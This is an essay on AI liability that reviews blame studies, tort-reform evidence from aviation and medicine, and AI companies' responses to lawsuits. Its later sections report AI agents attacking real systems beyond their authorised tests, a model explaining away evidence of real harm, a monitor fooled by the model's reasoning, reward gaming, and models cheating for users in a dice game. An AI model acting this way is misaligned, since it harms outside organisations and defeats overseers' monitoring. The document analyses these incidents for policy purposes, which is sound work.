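If people blame an AI system more when it seems to have a mind, a company might protect itself by giving its product a name and a personality. Joo's participants rated each AI's ability to plan, intend and feel on a seven-point scale. Each extra point was associated with 3.8 percentage points more responsibility for the AI and about 3 percentage points less for the company, with no significant change in the programmer's share. These are correlations, and people who already want to excuse a company may be more inclined to see a mind in its software.

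Joo also ran experiments that varied how the AI was described. One group read about an AI that distributed vaccines unfairly, and another read about the same AI but was told that his name was Tay, he had a dog, he liked hiking and his favourite film was *Star Wars*. Across the studies, Joo concludes that perceiving a mind in an AI makes people more likely to blame it. The evidence that people then blame the company less is weaker. The press release in Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* says people assigned the company less blame "when asked to distribute blame", a format in which blaming one party more means blaming another less.

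*Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) reports a subtler test that changed only the grammar of a story. The researchers told 122 American students about "Dr. A.I.", a medical chatbot whose home cure for a cold killed one person and put several others in hospital. In one version, the chatbot "made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the other, the company had designed a tool that generated the recommendation. Students with little experience of AI held the chatbot more responsible in the first version, but experienced students did not.

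Petersen and Almor also report that students held the company less responsible when the text presented the chatbot as an agent rather than a tool, but this reduction appears only in a statistical model that accounts for students' experience with AI. The company's average responsibility rating was slightly higher when the chatbot was presented as an agent (72 out of 100) than as a tool (69). Because the result depends so heavily on the analysis, it needs repeating before anyone bases a legal strategy on it, or a law to prohibit that strategy.

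Nguyen and colleagues found at most a weak link between blaming the AI and seeing a mind in it. Participants who thought their everyday chatbots could plan or feel pain assigned hardly more fault to the fictional systems than other participants did. This result doesn't show whether a particular description changes a verdict, but it counts against the idea that people blame machines mainly because they see them as humanlike. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from September 2026, also raises the concern that companies could evade blame by pointing to their "agent", and says that controlled and long-term research on the effects of such language is still needed.

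So far, humanlike descriptions seem to make some people blame the machine more, without reliably making them blame the company less. Giving a chatbot a personality would therefore be a poor way for a developer to avoid liability, especially as the personality may itself become part of a design claim, as it did in the case against Character Technologies.

### What the developer did, and what the user asked for

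*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* reports experiments with British and American participants that bear more directly on safety work. In the scenario, an AI system hacked bank accounts, and participants rated everyone involved from 0 to 100. In one version, the developer had found in testing that the system could attack banks and released it anyway to beat competitors. In another, the developer had never run the tests. Participants judged the developer about equally harshly in both.

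This result is encouraging for testing, because participants did not blame a developer less for being unaware of a problem. A law that requires knowledge, by contrast, can give developers a reason not to test. The two versions also differed in what the user had asked for, which may have affected the comparison. More importantly, no version included a developer that ran the tests and fixed the problems it found, so the experiments don't show whether the public would forgive a careful developer after an accident. A developer that expects the same blame either way gains no reputational benefit from being careful.

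Adding the developer to the story lowered blame ratings for the user but barely changed those for the AI. A plaintiff who names the developer may therefore weaken the defence that the user misused the AI, even before arguing about any particular flaw.

Blame for the user depended heavily on the instruction. A user who told the system to hack bank accounts scored 87 for blame, and the system scored 47. When the user asked only for money and the system chose hacking by itself, the user's score fell to 50 and the system's rose to 74. The scores changed little more when the system also chose the goal. Participants in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) were harder on users who had asked for nothing wrong. In every scenario, they faulted the person talking to a badly behaved AI, often for not leaving or switching to another model, though some thought the programmer was to blame. A company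 sued over a companion chatbot could expect some jurors to blame the user in the same way, even if the user was in no state to end the conversation.

The lower blame for vague instructions creates an opportunity for dishonest users, and there is evidence that people take it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid people according to the die rolls they reported, from one cent for a one to six cents for a six. About 95 percent were honest when they reported ten rolls themselves. When they delegated the reporting to a machine, honesty depended on how they gave the instructions:

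| How people reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Wrote an explicit rule for the machine | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

The last figure exaggerates how many people were dishonest, because it counts anyone who moved the dial even one notch from full accuracy. But the main pattern held when the researchers looked at the size of the reported rolls instead. Köbis and colleagues think people cheat more when they can get the machine to do it without explicitly telling it to lie.

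When people wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and they asked for about as much from human helpers as from machines. In a second task, where cheating on tax took money from the Red Cross, people told machines to declare 82.9 percent of their income and told human helpers to declare 85 percent. Humans and machines differed more in how often they obeyed. Human helpers carried out roughly 25 to 40 percent of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. The AI models carried out about 60 percent in the tax task and 95 percent in the dice game.

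This evidence concerns users, not developers. The sums were a few cents, nobody faced punishment, and the models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) are now old. It still weakens the case for relying on users to prevent misuse, because the people most tempted to cheat were those who could set a goal and leave the method to the machine, and bystanders blame such users much less than those who explicitly ask for the crime.

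Companies can reduce the temptation through the interface, for example by not offering a dial that runs from accuracy to profit. They can also train or instruct the model to refuse. In the dice game, three of the four models usually cheated even after general reminders about honesty. They mostly stopped only when the user's own instructions ended with a flat ban on misreporting the rolls. The developer of a general-purpose model can't write such a ban for every task its customers might think of, but the deployer of a tax-filing agent can easily write one for tax returns.

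## What happened when other industries' liability changed

Legislatures have sometimes moved the cost of accidents from one party to another, and economists have compared behaviour before and after. These studies can test the predictions of economic models against real safety decisions by pilots, doctors and manufacturers.

### Aircraft makers and pilots

The closest parallel to moving responsibility from an AI developer to its users is the change in liability for small aircraft in the United States. Until 1994, a manufacturer could be sued over any plane it had ever built, and thousands of planes from the 1930s and 1940s were still flying. Cessna and Beech stopped making small planes, and Piper went bankrupt. The General Aviation Revitalization Act then ended manufacturers' liability for planes with fewer than 20 seats once they were 18 years old. From then on, owners and pilots bore most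 of the losses when an older plane crashed. People injured on the ground could still sue the manufacturer, as could victims of a defect it had hidden from the regulator.

When a manufacturer stops being liable, it and its customers normally both change their behaviour, so it is hard to tell whose response altered the accident rate. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) avoided this problem because the manufacturers stopped being liable for planes they had designed at least 18 years earlier and could do little about. The study followed 20,000 planes, drawn from a register of more than 210,000, from 1982 to 2003.

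Once owners could no longer sue, a plane's yearly chance of an accident fell by about 11 percent, from 0.74 percent to 0.66 percent. The drop was almost the same for planes that turned 18 after 1994. An imaginary 1987 law had no effect in the same analysis, which suggests that turning 18 does not in itself make accidents less likely. A stricter comparison of 17-year-old and 19-year-old planes showed a drop of about 15 percent, which was not statistically significant. The main figure was 13.6 percent in the version published in 2012, according to Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013).

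Pilots seem to have achieved this by flying less and more carefully. They retired old planes sooner and cut their night flying by about two-thirds, though they had never done much of it. Other precautions were harder to measure because the records covered only planes that had crashed, and careful pilots crash less. Helland and Tabarrok therefore looked at crashes that investigators had blamed on the weather alone, which should happen to careful and careless pilots more or less at random. The pilots in those crashes had taken about 10 percent more of the recorded precautions, such as filing a flight plan or having the plane inspected.

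The breakdown by type of accident is the weakest part of the study. In the 2008 version, only minor accidents fell. They made up 12 percent of the total, so they would have had to disappear almost entirely to produce the overall result, an effect that Helland and Tabarrok themselves call too large. Their estimate of 58 lives saved a year assumes that fatal crashes fell in proportion, which this breakdown does not support. The published version does report a decline in major accidents that did not involve mechanical failure.

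A smaller effect on serious crashes would fit Shavell's point that people already have a strong reason to avoid harms that money cannot compensate for. AI users may also respond less than pilots, who are licensed and regularly trained. Helland and Tabarrok doubt that consumers would respond the same way in industries with less regulation and less safety information.

The study provides no evidence that a developer freed from liability would build safer models, because it deliberately excludes how manufacturers responded. The Act also kept most of the incentive to design new planes well. Manufacturers remained liable for a plane's first 18 years, and later damages matter less when a plane is being designed because, at 5 percent interest, a dollar of damages 18 years away is worth only 42 cents today.

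A developer that runs its model on its own servers can retrain or withdraw it, so ending its liability for older models would remove a reason to keep fixing them. The comparison with old planes works better for a model that people have downloaded, because the developer can't recall it.

In *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, Nelson and Drews (2008) studied accidents from 1981 to 2000 and found that manufacturers' liability had made flying more dangerous. Manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775 percent between 1976 and 1986. Nelson and Drews attribute a 90 percent fall in sales of new planes to this increase, and estimate that the accident rate rose by 25 to 35 percent because the fleet aged as a result. Higher prices also led more people to buy homebuilt planes, which crash more often. Very high interest rates in the early 1980s probably also reduced sales, since many buyers borrow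 to pay for a plane.

Strict liability for AI could likewise push people towards models that hobbyists have modified and that nobody takes responsibility for. The argument about ageing is less convincing for AI because models do not wear out as planes do. A newer model may even be more dangerous than an older one because it is more capable.

### Doctors, hospitals and shared liability

Changes in malpractice law give better evidence about the party whose work causes the harm. Currie and MacLeod (2006), in *First Do No Harm?*, used a tenth of the birth records from American states that changed their laws between 1989 and 2001. Some states capped damages for pain and suffering. Others restricted joint and several liability, so that a patient could collect the whole award only from a defendant who was at least 50 percent at fault. The two reforms had opposite effects:

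| Outcome | Cap on damages | Limit on joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| Preventable complications | Up 6% | Down 13% |
| Caesarean sections | Up 5% | Down 7% |
| Complications doctors can't prevent | No effect | No effect |
| Newborns in poor condition at birth | No effect | No effect |

A cap makes errors cheaper, so the decline in care is unsurprising. Currie and MacLeod explain the second result by noting that hospitals had often paid for doctors' mistakes. Once patients could no longer collect everything from a hospital with a small share of the fault, doctors faced more of the consequences of their own mistakes. The caesarean results fit this explanation because doctors earned about twice as much from a caesarean as from a normal delivery. Some had apparently been performing unnecessary caesareans for the money, and did so more often when lawsuits were less of a threat.

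The timing of the changes supports a causal effect. A new law applies only to later births, but when a court strikes a law down, the old rules apply to earlier births too. Doctors who expected a court to remove a cap therefore had a reason to become more careful in advance. Caesarean rates fell in the year before courts removed caps but did not change in the year before new laws took effect.

Doctors had mainly non-financial reasons to avoid malpractice suits. Insurance covered nearly all claims, and insurers set premiums by specialty and area, not by a doctor's own record. But a suit took time and caused distress, and any payment went into a federal database that hospitals could search. By contrast, Google and Character.AI settled with several families on undisclosed terms. A public register of such settlements might encourage precaution even where an insurer pays.

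Later research casts doubt on the caesarean figures. They depend on how one treats the 1.6 percent of births with no recorded method of delivery, and the effects are not statistically significant when those births are excluded. *Relationship Between Malpractice Litigation Pressure and Rates of Cesarean Section* (2009) even found fewer caesareans in states with caps, as one would expect if doctors perform them to protect themselves from lawsuits.

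*How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026), a review funded by a grant from a hospital association, found no clear effect of malpractice reforms on obstetric procedures. Ten results showed a decrease, ten showed an increase and 30 showed no effect. The evidence on the quality of obstetric care is more consistent for limits on joint and several liability, with six results showing improvement, three showing no effect and none showing deterioration. One of the improvements comes from Toshiaki Iizuka's study of hospital records from 1994 to 2007. According to *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics*, the study found that preventable complications fell after these limits and rose after caps on punitive damages.

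Courtemanche and Garuccio also describe a study by Michael Frakes and Anupam Jena of states that raised the standard of care for doctors. Injuries to mothers and preventable complications fell in areas where care had been poor, but not where it was already good. A negligence standard for AI might similarly make the least careful developers catch up without requiring anything more of the best.

The effect of limiting joint and several liability may extend beyond medicine. Carvell, Currie and MacLeod (2009), in *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability*, studied accidental deaths across the United States from 1981 to 2004, excluding car crashes and drug overdoses. Such deaths fell by 2.8 percent after states limited the rule, which would amount to about 1,400 lives a year if every state did so. Deaths outside hospitals fell by a similar amount, so better emergency treatment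 is an unlikely explanation. But Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd had earlier found no significant effect. Carvell and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to having excluded overdoses, which rarely lead to lawsuits. Excluding them is reasonable, but such a small effect is less convincing if it depends on that choice.

These results may not count against the proposal by Nguyen and colleagues to make careless AI companies jointly liable, because the rich defendant in the hospital cases was often not the one who had made the mistake. An AI developer is often both the richest defendant and the one with the most control over the model. When it is both, joint liability would strengthen its incentive to take care, though a small deployer might take less care if it expected victims to sue the developer.

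Carvell and colleagues show why the effect depends on whether one party's care can replace the other's. It can when a contractor supervises a subcontractor closely enough to catch every mistake. If courts can't observe how careful each party was, dividing the damages between them leaves both with too little reason to take care. The injury to the distressed user is this kind of case, because either a firmer refusal by the model or a filter in the companionship app would have prevented it. In other cases both parties have to be careful, as when two mechanics service different parts of a plane and a mistake by either will bring it down. Dividing the damages can then produce too much care. States have applied one rule to both kinds of accident, so a court can't decide what to do about a chatbot from the average effect on all accidental deaths.

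### Suppliers of materials for implants

Implant makers depended on materials from much larger companies, as many AI deployers depend on models from a few developers. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after widespread problems with its implants. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for them and could afford to pay. Suppliers had routinely warned device makers that they took no responsibility for testing implants, but the warnings did not prevent lawsuits. DuPont and other suppliers began to withdraw from the market for implant materials.

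*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. It excluded jaw and breast implants, the main subjects of the lawsuits. Patenting of the remaining implants fell by 36 percent relative to other devices after 1990. American companies cut back more than foreign ones, which had easier access to suppliers abroad, so a general loss of interest in implants is an unlikely explanation. The suppliers' research on polymers did not decline.

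In 1998, Congress exempted suppliers from liability for implants they had not helped design or produce. Patenting recovered four to five years later, although Galasso and Luo offer this only as an illustration, not a precise estimate of the law's effect. They put the cost of the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more. But patents do not measure safety, and a full account would subtract the injuries that some of the lost implants might have caused.

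This is the clearest case of liability making companies withhold a product. The suppliers stopped selling to customers who might get them sued, rather than making safer polymers. Galasso and Luo think the same could happen in AI and robotics, where harms are hard to predict and many of the companies building new products are small enough to go bankrupt. For example, a developer might refuse to supply companionship apps but keep its accounting customers. That could be a good result if companionship apps are as dangerous as the families suing Character Technologies allege, but it would be a bad one if the developer also dropped a well-run counselling service because it could not distinguish it from a companionship app.

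The comparison with polymers has limits. Implants brought DuPont very little of its revenue, so it could leave the market with little loss, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model can't abandon every risky use. Unlike a polymer, a model also generates the answers patients receive. In the running example, the model itself was the component that failed, so an exemption like the one Congress gave to suppliers of materials would excuse the company best placed to correct the failure.

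### Lawsuits, research and new products

A second study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024), matched major lawsuits against 45 leading medical device makers over their own products with the companies' applications to sell new products between 1995 and 2020. During a lawsuit, which lasted about seven years on average, a defendant was about 40 percent less likely to apply to sell a new product of the same kind. Applications from competitors selling similar products also fell, but by less. Applications for other kinds of device did not fall, and the defendants' applications recovered soon after the litigation ended.

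The devices that companies introduced during and after a lawsuit were safer than earlier ones, with a smaller share of reported problems involving death or injury. Patents also mentioned safety more often. This is some of the best evidence that lawsuits can both delay products and improve them. But part of the delay probably didn't improve safety. Lawsuits take up managers' time, and lawyers advise caution about redesigning a product during a case because the change may suggest that the original was defective. An AI developer that followed this advice would leave a known fault in a model people were still using.

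The companies facing lawsuits might have been about to slow down anyway, so Galasso and Luo checked their result using two features of American regulation that affected the number of lawsuits. One was a 2008 Supreme Court ruling that shielded devices that had passed the strictest federal review. The other was a reporting system that, from 1999 to 2019, kept reports of problems with about 100 kinds of device out of the public database. Both checks confirmed the main result.

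The hidden reports are relevant to AI because the likelihood of a lawsuit depended on how much of the information in them was public. If publishing incident reports makes lawsuits more likely, a developer that publishes them voluntarily puts itself at a disadvantage. Requiring every developer to report incidents would remove that disadvantage, as long as regulators could catch those that did not comply.

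A seven-year lawsuit would also outlast several generations of AI models, and the developer might have withdrawn the model in question long before the verdict. A medical device company can wait for a lawsuit to end before replacing a product, but an AI developer that waited that long would no longer have a model it could sell. AI lawsuits may therefore delay new products for less time than device lawsuits do. Whether they also make models safer depends on whether developers apply the lessons of one case to models that nobody has sued over yet.

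Higher liability does not always discourage research. In a 1993 study of large American companies in the 1980s, W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that companies with higher liability insurance costs generally spent more on research and development relative to their size, although the relationship reversed at very high costs. One explanation is that liability rewards companies for inventing safer products. But the study compared different companies instead of following them through a change in the law. A company with a new and risky product may need both more research and more insurance, without either causing the other.

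Galasso and Luo's earlier work, from 2017, found that patenting of medical devices fell when states changed the law to reduce doctors' liability for malpractice. Doctors who worry about lawsuits want equipment that prevents injuries, and manufacturers respond to that demand. Liability for deployers might similarly lead developers to build safer models, provided deployers can tell which models are safer. A small company choosing a chatbot model has much less evidence to consult than a hospital buying a scanner, which can draw on years of published studies.

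Research can also grow when liability falls. Under a 1986 law, Americans injured by certain childhood vaccines must claim compensation from a fund before they can sue the manufacturer. Amy Finkelstein found that this law and two policies that encouraged vaccination were together associated with a 2.5-fold increase in clinical trials of new vaccines. The other two policies directly raised demand for vaccines, and the number of trials does not measure whether vaccines became safer. The fund itself does not reward safety either, because every manufacturer pays the same tax per dose to finance it. Vaccine makers, unlike most AI developers, must still satisfy a regulator before they can sell a product.

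### Accidents that nobody counts

Researchers could measure an 11 percent fall in plane crashes because American investigators record nearly all of them and a register lists the planes that did not crash. AI has no equivalent records. If a country changed its liability law and harmful incidents involving AI agents fell by 11 percent, from 600 comparable incidents to 533, a statistical test would have only about an even chance of distinguishing the fall from random variation. California alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents about 80 times, and those incidents were not all alike. Nobody knows how many chatbot conversations end in self-harm. Researchers could therefore be unable to tell for years whether a law had made AI considerably safer or more dangerous.

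The pilots and doctors also knew which precautions to take. Pilots could avoid flying at night, and obstetricians have long known how to prevent many complications. Where no precaution was available, as with breech births, changing the law had no effect. This fits Tsoy's prediction that liability encourages safety work only if the work can prevent the accidents in question. Developers already know how to test for the short-story trick, so liability for that failure has a good chance of making them more careful. They know much less about how to stop a capable agent from pursuing its task in a way nobody anticipated. Liability might still lead them to fund research into that problem, but the studies of pilots and doctors can't show whether it would, because neither group had to discover a new method.

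The size of the losses also differs. Malpractice claims are frequent and rarely exceed a doctor's insurance, so an insurer can predict roughly what it will pay each year. Losses from a rare catastrophe caused by an AI system could exceed the combined value of the developer and its insurer. The jaw implants are the nearest example, and a discouraging one, because Vitek's bankruptcy left its patients looking for someone else to sue and made suppliers wary of companies whose implants had harmed nobody.

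## How AI companies and their insurers have responded

AI companies have made many safety changes since families, victims and states began to sue them, but it is hard to tell which changes the lawsuits caused. A suit over a death or a hack is usually filed within weeks of newspaper stories, letters from regulators and resignations, and any of these could make a company act. A company can't have made a change in response to a suit filed later, though it may have acted because it expected one.

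### Chatbots and teenagers

Character Technologies announced safety changes on 22 October 2024, the day Megan Garcia sued it. It said it was altering its models for users under 18, adding a notice after an hour of use and rewording the reminder that its characters are not real people. These changes would have taken more than a day to design, so the suit probably affected the timing of the announcement more than the changes themselves.

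A year later, on 29 October 2025, the company made a much bigger change, announcing that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s within a month. By then a judge had let most of Garcia's claims proceed and more families had sued. The Federal Trade Commission had also demanded information about the app's effects on children, and the day before the announcement two senators had introduced a bill to keep minors off AI companions. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators as reasons for the change, but not lawsuits. This omission is weak evidence that the lawsuits had no influence, since a defendant has good reason not to say that a lawsuit was right.

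The ban also lost the company fairly few users, because by its own account minors made up less than a tenth of them. Like the developer in the earlier example who blocks a topic instead of improving the answers, the company removed the users most likely to bring a strong claim, while an adult in the same distress could still talk to the chatbot.

OpenAI acted faster after Adam Raine's parents sued on 26 August 2025. That day it published a post admitting that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. A week later it promised parental controls, which it launched on 29 September. The controls alert parents when the system detects signs of acute distress. In mid-September OpenAI also announced that it would estimate users' ages from their behaviour, and it began to do so widely in January 2026.

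Pressure from the attorneys general of California and Delaware is the main rival explanation. They wrote to OpenAI about child safety on 5 September 2025, while reviewing its plan to restructure so that it could raise money more freely. They could have blocked that plan, which was worth far more to OpenAI than any one damages claim. But the lawsuit was part of the reason for their interest. California's Rob Bonta had discussed the lawsuit with Sam Altman and said he was "encouraged" by what OpenAI had done since, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). A lawsuit can therefore change a company's behaviour by giving facts to an official who has more power over the company than the plaintiff does.

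OpenAI took some legal risk by introducing parental controls so soon. California courts don't let plaintiffs use a later repair to prove negligence, but since 1974 they have allowed it as evidence in strict liability claims over defective products. The Raines had made both kinds of claim, so the controls could help them show that a safer design was practical. OpenAI went ahead anyway, probably because it was more worried about another death or about regulators.

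### xAI blames its users, then changes its tool

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X found that xAI's chatbot Grok would undress women in photographs on request. Elon Musk, who controls both businesses, wrote on 3 January that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. His statement reflected the misuse view, as did the first restriction. On 9 January X limited Grok's image generation on the network to paying subscribers, whose payment details it holds. That made users easier to identify and punish, but Grok could still produce the same pictures.

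On 14 January X said it would stop Grok from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator had opened an investigation that could lead to a fine of up to 10 percent of worldwide revenue. California Attorney General Rob Bonta also announced an investigation on 14 January. Ashley St. Clair sued over altered photographs of her a day later, so her suit can't explain the restriction, although xAI may have expected suits like it.

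xAI restricted users while it held them responsible for Grok's sexualised images, then restricted the model itself after governments held the company responsible. The shift in blame may explain the change, but xAI may also just have tried the easier measure first. The restrictions on the model were incomplete, and Reuters reporters still obtained sexualised images from Grok in tests some weeks later.

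### OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI made most of its changes after the Hugging Face attack before anyone sued over it.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Outside events |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | Disclosed the attack | |
| 18 August | Announced a pause in some frontier training and stricter monitoring | |
| 12 September | Altman promised deep access for outside evaluators | Anthropic had made a similar promise; California opened its investigation that month |
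| 20 September to 1 October | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | |
| 28 September | Published first guidelines for safety cases | LASST sued the next day |
| 16 November | Named four outside assessors | California sued the same day |
| 18 November | Described its controls from training to release | |

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company moved resources to safety during the August pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the slowdown to the attack and to early evidence that the company's upcoming model Astra might be "Critical" in cybersecurity, the highest danger level in OpenAI's own rules for powerful models. OpenAI wrote those rules before the attack, so it might have slowed down somewhat even if the agents had stayed inside their test environment.

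The new monitoring adds substantial overhead to training, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*. The article reports that OpenAI halts any process that sets off an alarm unless staff can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A company that expected to blame the agents and pay nothing would have had little financial reason to accept that overhead. But OpenAI also had to consider its customers and staff, and its own infrastructure had just been attacked. California alleges that OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to some of the company's critical systems, which a developer has an interest in preventing under any liability rule.

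Staff were putting pressure on OpenAI too. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, linked Altman's talk of a joint pause with rival labs to resignations, viral warnings from former researchers and disclosures about agents escaping together. OpenAI was also so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A pause in training can free chips for paying customers, which lowers the financial cost of pausing. Nobody has shown that this influenced the decision, but it is a reason not to treat the whole length of a pause as a sacrifice for safety.

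The September pause is better evidence of a change in behaviour, because a much smaller event set it off. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for eleven days after a research model gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*. LASST alleges that in July, by contrast, OpenAI resumed its tests two days after taking a compromised system offline.

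A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power companies already write them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run based on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star", since nobody can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft. A judge in a negligence case could compare what the developer wrote before a run with what it then did, so a company that feared only lawsuits might prefer not to write such a document.

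By November OpenAI was training frontier models without live internet access. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the job stops automatically, and a central system can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The attack on Hugging Face lasted about 60 hours, so the automatic stop is more important than the 35-second cutoff, which only helps once someone has noticed the attack.

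### The evaluators who arrived on the day of the lawsuit

On 16 November, the day California sued it, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four independent evaluators, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Mills (2026) pointed out the timing in *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*.

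The lawsuit did not cause the programme, however. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is dated 13 November and describes terms the two sides had already negotiated. In September, OpenAI had published the principles it wanted assessors to follow (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Altman had made his promise even earlier, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, treats it as a response to Anthropic's. He adds that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do this, although OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling commitments under the White House Accord. California's investigation had also begun by September, so OpenAI may have chosen the announcement date with a lawsuit in mind.

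The programme gives assessors less than the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages, the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx told NPR. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

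Fear of liability could explain some of these limits. By November OpenAI faced a subpoena and at least one lawsuit over the attack, and plaintiffs could try to question an assessor about anything she had read in staff messages. Protecting trade secrets and employees' privacy would explain the same limits, and no evidence shows which of these motives played a part. If liability played a part, it gave OpenAI reason both to invite outside experts and to show them less.

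OpenAI's outside testing began with GPT-4, long before the attack, and the older terms were stricter about publication. The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) require testers to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing research. A tester's findings about an unreleased model counted as OpenAI's confidential information. Apollo Research has since obtained the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. This lets outsiders judge how far to trust a favourable report, though it doesn't let an assessor see anything more. Apollo is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), while Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks.

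### How Anthropic's diagnosis changed its repairs

Anthropic published two different explanations of the same incidents within six weeks. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found that Claude models had broken into three organisations. In each test, Anthropic had told the model to find a hidden piece of data, a "flag", in a simulated network without internet access. The internet connection was actually open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests.

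Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then stopped after identifying the target as real.

In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It said the models had attacked real systems because they reasonably believed these were part of the exercise. In line with this explanation, Anthropic planned to monitor tests continuously, tighten its checks on outside companies and tell models more clearly what they may attack. But it also said that Mythos 5 had gone further than it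 should have, and promised more training to address this.

On 9 September Anthropic withdrew the explanation. Its researchers had rerun the models from particular points in the incidents, changing the evidence the models saw. When the researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same computer outputs without the earlier steps were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless about harm and had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it finish the task, which the company calls biased reasoning.

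The models also behaved differently from one another in these reruns. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack, so clearer instructions would probably help it. The research model seemed the best behaved of the three in July, but it kept attacking in most reruns, so its earlier decision to stop may have been luck.

| What Anthropic found | What it changed |
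|---|---|
| The test environment was open to the internet | Testers should verify that it is closed before every evaluation |
| The prompt wrongly stated that there was no internet access | Prompts should forbid access instead of claiming it doesn't exist |
| Models look for other routes when a task is impossible | Testers should confirm that each task has a solution |
| Models explained away evidence of real harm | New tests for this behaviour, and work on the training that may encourage it |
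| A monitor believed the model's explanations | More robust monitoring, with an extra monitor in the meantime |

A company that blamed only the open connection would have closed it and kept a monitor that a model's reasoning could mislead. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews a model's actions and written reasoning after the event, flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions because the reasoning kept calling the environment a simulation. When the monitor saw only the actions, it flagged about half. Other labs may have the same weakness. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR has told Congress many of them rely mainly on AI systems to watch their test models.

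A test by the UK's AI Security Institute supports the second diagnosis. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The internet connection was open on purpose, so a misconfiguration can't explain these actions. The institute has also stopped leaving the internet open by default. It makes sense to fix both the model and the test environment, because a sealed environment protects outsiders while researchers try to correct the model, and a better model limits the damage when someone forgets to seal the environment.

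The evidence that Anthropic has corrected the model is weaker. In a simulated version of the incidents, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely before it investigated the incidents, so it can't attribute the improvement to a fix for that fault. It found no single cause in the training. The newer models also took harmful actions only after correctly saying that they were in a simulation.

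Much of Anthropic's alignment spending came before the incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February the company discarded three days of a model's training after the model learned to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found faults in more than 10 percent of the tasks. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy that spring. There were no lawsuits over rogue agents at the time. A model that cheats on its tasks is both a worse product and a more dangerous one, so companies have a commercial reason to do some alignment work regardless of who is liable.

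Later experiments suggested that this work matters for safety. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 faulty tasks that rewarded cheating. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, a model trained this way carried out the attack in 38 percent of runs, while none of Anthropic's ordinary models did. A court deciding whether a developer could have prevented such an attack would find this kind of evidence more useful than a general statement that models are unpredictable.

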